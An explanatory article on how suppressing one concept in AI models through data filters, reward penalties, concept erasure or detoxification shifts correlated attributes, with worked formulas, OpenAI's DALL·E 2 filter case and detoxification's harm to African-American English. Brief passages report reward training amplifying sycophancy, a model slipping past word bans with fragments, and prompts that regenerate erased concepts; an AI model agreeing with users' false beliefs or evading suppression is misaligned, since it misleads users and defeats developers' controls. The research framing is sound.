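# How suppressing one concept in an AI model changes the attributes correlated with it

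## What it means to suppress a concept, and how other attributes can move

Developers often train or edit an AI model to stop it from producing one thing, such as nudity, toxic language, a social bias or help with a crime, and other properties of its output tend to change as well. In a small, harmless example from *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for essays in flowing prose without headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The formatting disappeared, and the model's em dashes fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words, although the request had not mentioned dashes.

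The formatting was the *target concept*, which is what someone is trying to stop the model from producing or using. The em dash was a *correlated attribute*, a property that occurs with the target concept more or less often than it would by chance. *Spillover* is any change in an attribute that the suppression did not target. Its size varies considerably between models. The same request barely changed the em dash rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which fell from 10.62 to 9.10 per 1,000 words, and the slight rises in two other models were within sampling noise.

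### How the models produce output

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called *weights*, stay the same from one request to the next, while the numbers that pass through the units during a request are called *activations*. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as politeness, varies along a line, called a *direction*, in the space of activations. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), directions can also govern character traits. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations.

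A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Training runs the other way, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, describe. A program spoils a real image a little at each step,

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · noise,

where β_t sets how much noise enters at step t, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the spoiled image. Once it can do that, it can begin with pure noise, subtract what it predicts, and repeat. The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into lists of numbers, and then through *cross-attention*, in which each location in the emerging picture takes a weighted average of contributions from all the words. Where a couch is forming, the weight on "couch" should be high, and so should the weight on "blue" if the prompt asks for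 a blue couch. Nothing in the arithmetic forces "blue" to stay there.

Both kinds of model get most of their abilities from *pre-training* on a very large body of text or images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers then refine the models. In supervised *fine-tuning*, they continue training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, often based on human preferences, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, can use either technique.

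### Five places to intervene

A developer who wants less of something can act on the training data, the training signal, the weights, the activations or the prompt. OpenAI used three of these against a single verbal habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, with use of "goblin" in ChatGPT up 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of the habit came from a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI removed the reward from the training signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction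 to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

*Concept erasure* means editing a trained model, usually by changing its weights, so that it no longer generates or represents a chosen concept. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits that compute new weights directly from a formula, and interventions at the time of use that leave the weights unchanged. Many of these interventions modify the activations, for instance by removing their component along one direction. Terminology varies between papers. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, call the same task concept unlearning, whereas Xie and colleagues reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training examples.

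Erasure by fine-tuning often uses a *retain set*, examples that help preserve the model's other behaviour. AdvUnlearn, one of the methods that Xie and colleagues survey, runs the original and edited models on prompts for other concepts and penalises the average squared difference between their noise predictions. Such a penalty protects attributes outside the set only indirectly.

*Detoxification* is the goal of reducing the toxic text a language model produces, and developers have pursued it at different stages. They have fine-tuned models on non-toxic text, adjusted activations during generation, and sampled several answers to keep the least toxic.

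### Kinds of spillover

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, give spillover a formula. If a developer pushes on trait A, the spillover onto trait B is

S(A → B) = (score of B after the push on A) − (score of B in the original model).

The scores come from a second language model, which rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers convert the ratings to log-odds so that differences near the ends of the scale do not shrink, then average over the test questions and divide by a standard deviation. They mostly raised traits instead of suppressing them, but the subtraction works the same way for both. Over 237 successful runs, the other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the trait they were trying to change.

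Part of that shift has nothing to do with A. When the same researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-9B on data designed not to bring out any particular trait, its traits still moved about half as far as in ordinary spillover. They use the term *drift* for changes that recur whatever the target is. Drift counts as spillover, but correlation with the target concept can't explain it, so a study without a neutral training run for comparison will overestimate how much of the shift is due to the target.

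*Co-suppression* is spillover in which a correlated attribute becomes rarer or the model handles it worse. For example, after a developer trains a model to give no betting tips, it might make mistakes in school exercises about dice. *Amplification* is spillover in which the attribute becomes more frequent or stronger, or the model relies on it more. For example, after an image generator stops drawing cigarettes, nearly all the people in its café scenes might hold a coffee cup, whereas some used to smoke.

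The two can occur together, so a description of either must name the attribute. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that detoxification damaged language models' handling of African-American English, which is co-suppression of the dialect. Standard English gains share because the dialect loses it, and the model may handle standard English no better than before, or even somewhat worse.

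In *attribute leakage*, a property that the prompt gave to the erased object appears on another object. For example, a model with umbrellas erased might produce a yellow bench when asked for a yellow umbrella beside a bench. The picture may contain just as much yellow as it would have without the erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) shows a real instance in which the blue of an erased couch moved to a potted plant.

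*Persona shift* involves many attributes at once. A *persona* is the stable set of traits, values and manners that a model shows across tasks. A stable persona can still behave differently in different settings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends, but has one persona throughout. If a company trains its model to stop joking in medical answers, and those answers become drier, that is the intended change. If the model also becomes curt about recipes, overconfident about history and cold toward a user in distress, its persona has shifted. One explanation is the persona selection model, an account by Marks and colleagues that *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.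 If that is right, training the model to change one trait could select a slightly different character, whose other traits also differ.

Spillover is easy to confuse with failed suppression, in which the target itself returns in another form. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a model that it loved snails and asked it only to continue lists of numbers. When they banned every digit, the model wrote the animal's name in 1.9% of list items. When they banned the name, it wrote fragments such as "sna" (2.6%), and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote two-letter beginnings (2.4%). The bans were meant to suppress the love of snails, so these results are failures to suppress the target and provide no evidence about correlated attributes.

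In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept removed the word for it from the output completely, but the text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Three meanings of "tied to"

The simplest link between a target and an attribute is a correlation in the data. The two appear together in the training material, so P(attribute | target), the probability of the attribute when the target is present, differs from P(attribute), its overall probability. Saddles and jockeys, for example, are correlated with horses. Wang and colleagues used this correlation to make image generators produce horses after the concept had been erased, with prompts that described a jockey at a racetrack but left out the word "horse". Because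 of a similar correlation, a filter that removed sexual images from the training data of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 also removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Freeburg suspects that a correlation explains the em dashes too, since text with markdown formatting uses dashes of all kinds as separators, but the dashes in the training corpora have not yet been counted.

A correlation can also come from the labels. Xu and colleagues trace the harm to African-American English partly to annotators who did not know the dialect and marked inoffensive sentences as toxic. A model trained on those labels learns to treat the dialect as part of toxicity. For words such as "gay" and "Muslim", the correlation comes partly from the comments themselves. Much abuse is directed at minorities, so these words are common in the toxic comments that researchers collect, and the labels on those comments may be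 correct. Reward scores can have the same effect as labels. Mentioning goblins raised the reward for a nerdy manner, even though a nerdy manner does not require them.

The remaining possibility is a shared internal representation. A horse and a donkey need never appear in the same picture for the model to process them in much the same way. Wang and colleagues measure this with an entanglement coefficient. They take the activations that a concept's prompts produce, widen that region by a small margin, and compute

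κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy) / (volume of the target's region).

A κ of 0 means that no other concept shares the concept's region. In the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimated κ is 0.89 for "dog", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". The number of related concepts does not explain the gap, because "castle" has six close neighbours, including fortress and palace, and "horse" has seven. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, which depend on the model and on where in it κ is measured. In a later model, SDXL, the estimate for "castle" is 0.72. Any edit that shifts the activations for "horse" will also shift some that the model uses to generate donkeys. Concepts may even overlap when their meanings are unrelated. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure guided by reference images can suppress unrelated things that share a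 shape or a pose.

A pair of attributes can have all three ties or only one. The difference matters in practice because better annotation would have prevented some of the damage to the dialect but none of the damage to the donkey.

### Changes that ought to happen

Some attributes should change along with the target concept. Saha and colleagues account for this in their test by dividing all concepts into an *erase set*, which holds the target and everything that falls under it, and a *preserve set*, which holds the rest. If a developer erases "car", then "red car" and "small car" should disappear too, while "bus" and "truck" should remain.

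Such a tree of categories settles which changes are acceptable for objects, but it helps less with properties that are neither part of the target nor independent of it. A generator that stops producing nudity should show less bare skin, but there is no reason for it to show fewer women, and whether it should show fewer swimmers is debatable. Hunter and colleagues point out that the character traits of power-seeking and self-preservation are related by nature, so we should expect a change in one to change the other. Their formula treats such a pair exactly like a pair with no evident connection, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes are acceptable.

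The decision can depend on the user. Many readers would consider the loss of Claude's em dashes an improvement. But Freeburg also counted dashes in eight published essays by human writers and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, so the instruction took the model from well inside the human range to just below it. OpenAI had to make a similar decision when it searched for other overused creatures. It found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

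## Why filtering or penalising one thing changes the mix of what remains

When a developer deletes part of a model's training data, the remaining material makes up a different share of the total, and a model that imitates the data will learn the new shares. If the deleted material is correlated with other attributes in the data, those attributes will become more or less common, even if the filter is perfect and the model keeps every concept separate.

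### The arithmetic of a filter

Let C be the target concept and A an attribute correlated with it. The filter discards every example that contains C. Among the examples with A, a fraction 1 − P(C | A) lack C and survive, so these survivors make up P(A)(1 − P(C | A)) of the original dataset. Dividing by the fraction of the whole dataset that survives gives A's new share:

P(A | not C) = P(A) · (1 − P(C | A)) / (1 − P(C)).

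Filtering out examples with concept C lowers the share of remaining examples that have attribute A if C is more common among examples with A than in the dataset overall, and raises it if C is less common among them. If A and C are independent, A's share stays the same.

Suppose 20% of a set of photographs show a beach, and a nudity filter flags 30% of the beach photographs and 5% of the others. It removes 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10% of the set.

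| | Removed | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6% | 14% | 20% | 15.6% |
| No beach | 4% | 76% | 80% | 84.4% |

Scenes without a beach make up a larger share of the filtered set, even though the filter removed some of them too. Of every 100 original photographs, 80 showed such scenes, and 76 of those remain. A model trained on the filtered set will draw kitchens and forests more often, which counts as amplification, even though it had fewer examples of them to learn from.

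A filter that removes only a small part of a dataset can still eliminate a small group. Removing 1% of the data barely changes the share of a group that makes up half of it, but that 1% could include every example of a rarer group.

### Penalties and rewards

Developers often make the target concept less likely without deleting anything. Let p_0(x) be the original probability of an output x, and let c(x) measure how much of the target it contains. A penalty of strength λ produces

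p_λ(x) = p_0(x) · exp(−λ · c(x)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the sum of p_0(x) · exp(−λ · c(x)) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The average of an attribute a is then E_λ[a] = Σ a(x) · p_λ(x). When λ increases slightly, the exponential contributes a factor of −c(x) to each term, and the change in Z(λ) contributes +E_λ[c]. Together they give

dE_λ[a]/dλ = −E_λ[a·c] + E_λ[a] · E_λ[c] = −Cov_λ(a, c).

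An attribute declines at a rate equal to its covariance with the target, so an attribute with negative covariance rises. In the beach example, with a and c equal to 1 or 0, the covariance starts at 0.06 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the initial slope is −0.04. By λ = 2, beaches have fallen to 16.2%, rather than the 12% a constant slope would give, because nudity has become rare and little covariance is left. As λ grows, the share approaches the filter's 15.6%.

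Reward training leads to the same formula. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its average reward minus KL/β, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible policy is then proportional to p_0(x) · exp(β · r(x)), where r is the reward. Setting r = −c and β = λ gives the penalty above.

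Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version for any strength of training. The total change in an attribute equals its covariance, under the original model, with exp(β · r), divided by Z. For an attribute that is either present or absent, this becomes

change = p · (1 − p) · (m_1 − m_0) / Z,

where p is the attribute's original frequency, and m_1 and m_0 are the averages of exp(β · r) with and without it. For the beaches, 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.741 − 0.957) / 0.914 = −0.038, which again gives 16.2%. The factor p · (1 − p) means that an attribute the model shows almost always, or almost never, will hardly move. When rewards vary by degree, the direction can even reverse under stronger training, because a few outputs with very high rewards come to dominate the averages.

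Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect without any training. If a program samples two photographs from the beach example and returns an unflagged one whenever it can, the share of beaches already drops to 16.0%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the covariance predicts the direction of change for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the rest. OpenAI's goblins also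 became more common because they were correlated with higher reward. The experiment rewarded answers rather than suppressing a target, but the same reasoning applies to a penalty, which is a negative reward. The exact formula assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates, so its predictions are more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

### The DALL·E 2 filter

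OpenAI observed this effect in 2022 while preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. It had trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images, and used them to filter a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images. To check the result, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image diffusion model, with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material. But when given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men.

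The company then counted words in the captions. Its filters had used only the images, so the captions were a separate measure of what had been removed. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

OpenAI suggested two explanations. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, even if it contained equal numbers of both. The classifiers may also have been biased because of how OpenAI defined the categories or built the classifiers. Both explanations fit the filtering formula if C stands for "flagged by the filter" instead of "actually sexual or violent". OpenAI had set the filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, even though this meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images were false alarms that did not violate OpenAI's content policy, but OpenAI did not report how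 these divided between women and men.

To repair the imbalance, the company gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had thinned out. Its illustration was a dataset split evenly between cats and dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remainder, and counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and weighted each surviving image by

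w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier assigns an 80% probability to an image having come from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Half of the classifier's training examples came from each dataset, so by Bayes' rule this weight equals the image's probability in the unfiltered data divided by its probability in the filtered data. Multiplying each image's probability in the filtered data by its weight therefore recovers the unfiltered distribution.

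The method would not work with a perfect classifier. Filtering makes every surviving image more probable by the same factor, 1 / (1 − P(C)), so a classifier that reproduced the filter exactly would give all survivors the same weight and leave their proportions unchanged. In the beach example, that weight would be 0.90 for every photograph. A cruder classifier that recognises only beaches would assign 0.20 / 0.156 = 1.29 to beach scenes and 0.80 / 0.844 = 0.95 to the rest, which restores beach scenes to their original 20%. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this reason, a linear probe on a small version of CLIP, which represents images and captions in a common space.

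With the weights applied, the reductions of 14% and 6% became a 1% reduction for one word and a 1% increase for the other, though OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear which word increased. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequencies. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts OpenAI had already found. But the weights only repeat surviving images, so they can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. They also return the dataset to its original bias instead of correcting it.

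### Why almost every CEO was a man

The drops in the caption counts are too small to explain the CEO pictures, so something else must have contributed. If the pictures had started out half women and half men, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would leave 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 47.8% women. CEO pictures surely did not start even, but if 20% of them showed women, the same removals would still leave 18.6%. Filtering alone could cut 20% to 2% only by discarding about 92% of the pictures of female CEOs.

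One possible cause is *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. The paper that introduced the GLIDE model (2021) notes that guidance amplified the model's biases. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models trained on deliberately biased images, bias rose with the strength of guidance, from below the level in the training data to above it.

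Under idealised assumptions, guidance of strength w changes the ratio of women to men in the output to

guided ratio = (ratio for the prompt) · (ratio for the prompt / ratio without a prompt)^w.

Suppose that women make up 40% of the CEO pictures and half of all pictures of people. At a guidance scale of 3.0, which GLIDE often used and which corresponds to w = 2, about 23% of the CEOs generated with guidance are women. If the filter removes women at the average rate everywhere, the ratios of women to men with and without the prompt shrink together, and the share falls only to 21%. If it instead removes half of the pictures of female CEOs, the share falls to 5% with guidance, compared with a fall from 40% to 26% without it. Guidance can thus turn a moderate loss around one prompt into a nearly total one, but only if the filter removed a much larger share of female CEOs than of other women.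 OpenAI did not report how many pictures of CEOs it removed.

Other causes would have affected both GLIDE models alike. One is that training captions are detailed, while test prompts are short and gender-neutral. Earlier work described by Roos and colleagues found that allowing for this difference removes much of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion. The number of denoising steps also matters. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer and changed only that number, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Such effects could give both models a higher share of male CEOs than the training data, but they don't explain why the filtered model was so much worse.

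Chance may have played some part, since OpenAI did not say how many CEO images it generated. If a model draws women 23% of the time, a set of ten images will include no more than one woman about 29% of the time, and a set of twenty about 4% of the time. The most plausible explanation is that the filter removed an unusually large share of pictures of professional women and guidance amplified the loss. Counting how many images with "ceo" in their captions were removed would settle the question.

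### Later image filters

For the next version, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It did this partly to enlarge the training set and partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

With the new filters, DALL·E 3 tended by default to produce people who looked white, female and young. It is unclear whether the filters caused the tendency to draw women, because OpenAI described all these tendencies as similar to DALL·E 2's and published no comparison of the same model trained with each set of filters. OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for more varied people. Such rewriting could explain why *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) later found that women made up 82% of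 the doctors and surgeons drawn by OpenAI's image generator.

The effect extends beyond gender. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that removing images of children from a model's training data also changed its results for "playground", "woman" and "mother".

Filtering out a concept can reduce a bias that links something else to that concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) examined how the rate of nude images varied with the country named in the prompt. This bias was weaker, but still present, in Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The new version also had a different text encoder, which may explain part of the reduction.

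### Whose text remains

Most large text corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers filter them for harmful content and quality. For the C4 corpus, they discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus with and without this step. They used a dialect classifier to label the documents and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of those labelled African-American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

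Much of the text the filter removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

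In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), the classifier labelled 447,032 of about 395 million documents as African-American English before the blocklist was applied, or 0.113%. Afterwards, it labelled 280,604 of about 365 million, or 0.077%. Using the earlier removal rate of 42%, the filtering formula predicts a share of about 0.07% after filtering. The dialect lost roughly a third of its share, while the rest of the corpus gained a negligible amount, less than 0.04 percentage points.

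These counts depend on a classifier built from tweets, which is unreliable on web pages. When native speakers of the dialect read a sample, they found its features in 45% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal rate for everyday writing in the dialect could therefore differ considerably from 37 or 42%. However, a separate tool for detecting grammatical features showed that every dialect feature it covered became less frequent after filtering. The omission of "is", as in "he running", was no longer the most common. The blocklist also had some of its intended benefit, because the native speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts to be inappropriate or stereotyped.

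Newer filters often use trained models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal samples of African-American English and the mainstream English associated with White Americans, and 13 were more likely to keep the mainstream texts. African-American English made up 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that keeps only highly educational pages, compared with 0.18% of the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Some of that gap may come from the choice of web pages rather than the filters.

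Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured which people filters remove from text. They took samples of a 2024 web crawl, matched the names in the samples to a database of 10.8 million people, and applied seven filters. The table shows four of these, including the C4 blocklist. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and from certain minorities in the West. The last column shows the result of applying the filtering formula to their figures. Before filtering, women made up 21.5% of mentions.

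| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial men removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

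Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, but the filters lower women's overall share by at most 0.3 percentage points. The losses are concentrated in particular groups. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, and women who worked as models were among the post-colonial women removed most frequently. The quality filters raised women's share by more than the harm filters lowered it, although nobody designed them with gender in mind.

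Those quality filters also increased the share of harmful text. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common in the remaining text than in the original. A developer who relied on a quality filter to clean up a corpus could therefore end up with a higher concentration of toxic text. It is hard to know how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers' survey of 55 technical reports found that developers now rarely release the code or results of their filtering.

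### Removing words instead of documents

Some of this damage occurs because filters remove text in large pieces. If one sentence of a biology article discusses a drug, a document filter discards the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep language models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the models' knowledge of biology.

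They filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data, either individually or as whole documents, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the rest. When both methods worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less. In terms of the formula, it lowered P(C | A) for biology, because it removed less biology text along with the medical text. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the best token filter also set medical learning back further, by as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. These models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable decline on multiple-choice tests of biology, other sciences or the humanities.

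That result also shows a limit of the filtering formula, which predicts how much of a subject remains in the data but not how well a model will learn it. A model can still answer the biology questions after losing some biology text, but it can also lose an ability that depended on the removed material. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach how to respond to toxic requests. They looked for the same problem in medicine and found the reverse. Their token-filtered models generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered one.

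## Detoxification and dialect

To make a language model less toxic, developers need a way to recognise toxic text, and they usually start with online comments that paid annotators have labelled. If the annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, systems built on their labels can repeat the mistake. Researchers have studied this most closely for African-American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its features include "be" for habitual actions ("he be working") and double negatives ("ain't nobody"). Papers also call it African American Language or African-American Vernacular English. They usually compare it with mainstream American English, which some call Standard American or White-aligned English.

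### From a wrong label to a changed model

The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether a swear word fits that definition depends on who is talking to whom, and annotators often can't tell. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) worked with 86,000 tweets whose annotators had seen only the text, without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. In an earlier experiment they cite, annotators rated tweets in African American English as less toxic once the researchers pointed out the dialect.

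If annotators often mark harmless sentences containing "ain't" as toxic, a classifier trained on their labels will give any sentence with "ain't" a higher toxicity score, even a friendly one. A developer who uses this classifier to delete training text, or to steer the model as it writes, reduces both abuse and the use of dialects with "ain't" in the model's output.

The penalty formula can separate the effect of real toxicity from the effect of mistakes. If the classifier's score is c + e, where c is the real toxicity of a text and e is the error, an attribute a changes at the rate

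dE_λ[a]/dλ = −Cov_λ(a, c) − Cov_λ(a, e).

The term with c would remain even if every label were correct. The term with e is zero if errors are equally common in texts with and without the attribute, so a prejudice shared by annotators harms a dialect much more than random carelessness does.

Suppose 20% of a corpus is in the dialect and, with the same proportions as in the beach photographs, 30% of the dialect text and 5% of the rest is actually toxic. (These figures are only for the arithmetic and do not describe real speakers.) Suppose the classifier also wrongly flags 40% of the harmless dialect text and 5% of the other harmless text.

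| | Dialect text kept | Other text kept | Dialect's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 14% | 76% | 15.6% |
| Labels with false alarms | 8.4% | 72.2% | 10.4% |

When training with a penalty begins, real toxicity contributes 0.040 to the covariance and labeling errors contribute 0.037, so the errors nearly double the pressure on the dialect. If the dialect were no more toxic than other text, perfect labels would leave its share at 20%, but the same false alarms would still reduce it to 13.6%.

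### Two experiments from 2021

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first was to fine-tune the model on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, adjusted the model's activations during generation to lower a toxicity classifier's score. The third, GeDi, used a smaller language model to change the probability of each candidate token. The fourth generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic. All four relied on the same labelled news-site comments. The researchers dropped comments on which annotators disagreed, but that does not remove mistakes that most annotators share.

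To measure the damage, they used *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. The test texts were tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in mainstream English.

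PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity on tweets in the dialect also rose disproportionately. The researchers tested GeDi at different strengths of detoxification, set by an exponent ω. GeDi weights each candidate token by the estimated probability that the text will be non-toxic if that token comes next, raised to the power ω. Compared with a token that is certainly harmless, a token with an estimate of 0.5 loses half its weight at ω = 1 and 97% at ω = 5. Perplexity on the dialect was about three times that on mainstream English before detoxification, and almost 400 times at the highest ω plotted.

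The figure of 400 overstates the damage a user would notice. A single word to which the model gives almost no probability can greatly increase its perplexity on a tweet, even if the model could still write a sensible reply. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite on all the texts. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the original and detoxified models, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. All the methods reduced toxicity. But more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the original model's, and they judged GeDi's more relevant only half as often for prompts in the dialect as for prompts in mainstream English. GeDi continued one dialect tweet, about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The other methods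 also strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in the dialect.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same disparity after filtering the training data. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that the Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. Filtering raised the models' *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity, more on tweets in African-American English than on those in mainstream English.

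Even without this filter, the loss was 5.53 on the dialect and 4.77 on the comparison text, so perplexity was already about 2.1 times as high on the dialect. Welbl and colleagues think this is probably because the dialect makes up very little of C4. The corpus's blocklist had already reduced that share, so even their unfiltered model was trained on filtered text.

The effect of filtering depended on whom a text was about as well as on its dialect. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering it predicted the sentences about actresses less well than those about male actors. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, yet filtering worsened the model's predictions of these sentences the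 most.

On average, human raters found the filtered models' text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as the original model's. A filter can also do serious damage while barely raising the loss, as Welbl and colleagues proved for filters that act on the output. Suppose such a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model's probability for a text is its original probability, times the chance that the filter accepts it, divided by the overall acceptance rate. That rate is at most 1, so the probability can't fall below ε times its original value, and the loss per token on an n-token text can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. For a text of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.046, so a filter could reject 99% of texts about actresses and hardly affect the loss.

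### How much of the damage comes from wrong labels

Besides wrong labels, the possible causes are a real correlation between the dialect and toxic text, a shortage of training text in the dialect, and the difference between the comments used for detoxification and the tweets used for testing.

A shortage of text in the dialect can explain why models handle it worse to begin with. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found such a gap in nine recent base models, which have had only pre-training. On reasoning problems written in both dialects, their loss was about 0.56 higher for the African-American English versions, making their perplexity 1.75 times as high. Models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also reasoned less well when the problem was in the dialect. Detoxification after pre-training can't have caused the gap in the base models, but filtering their pre-training data may have contributed.

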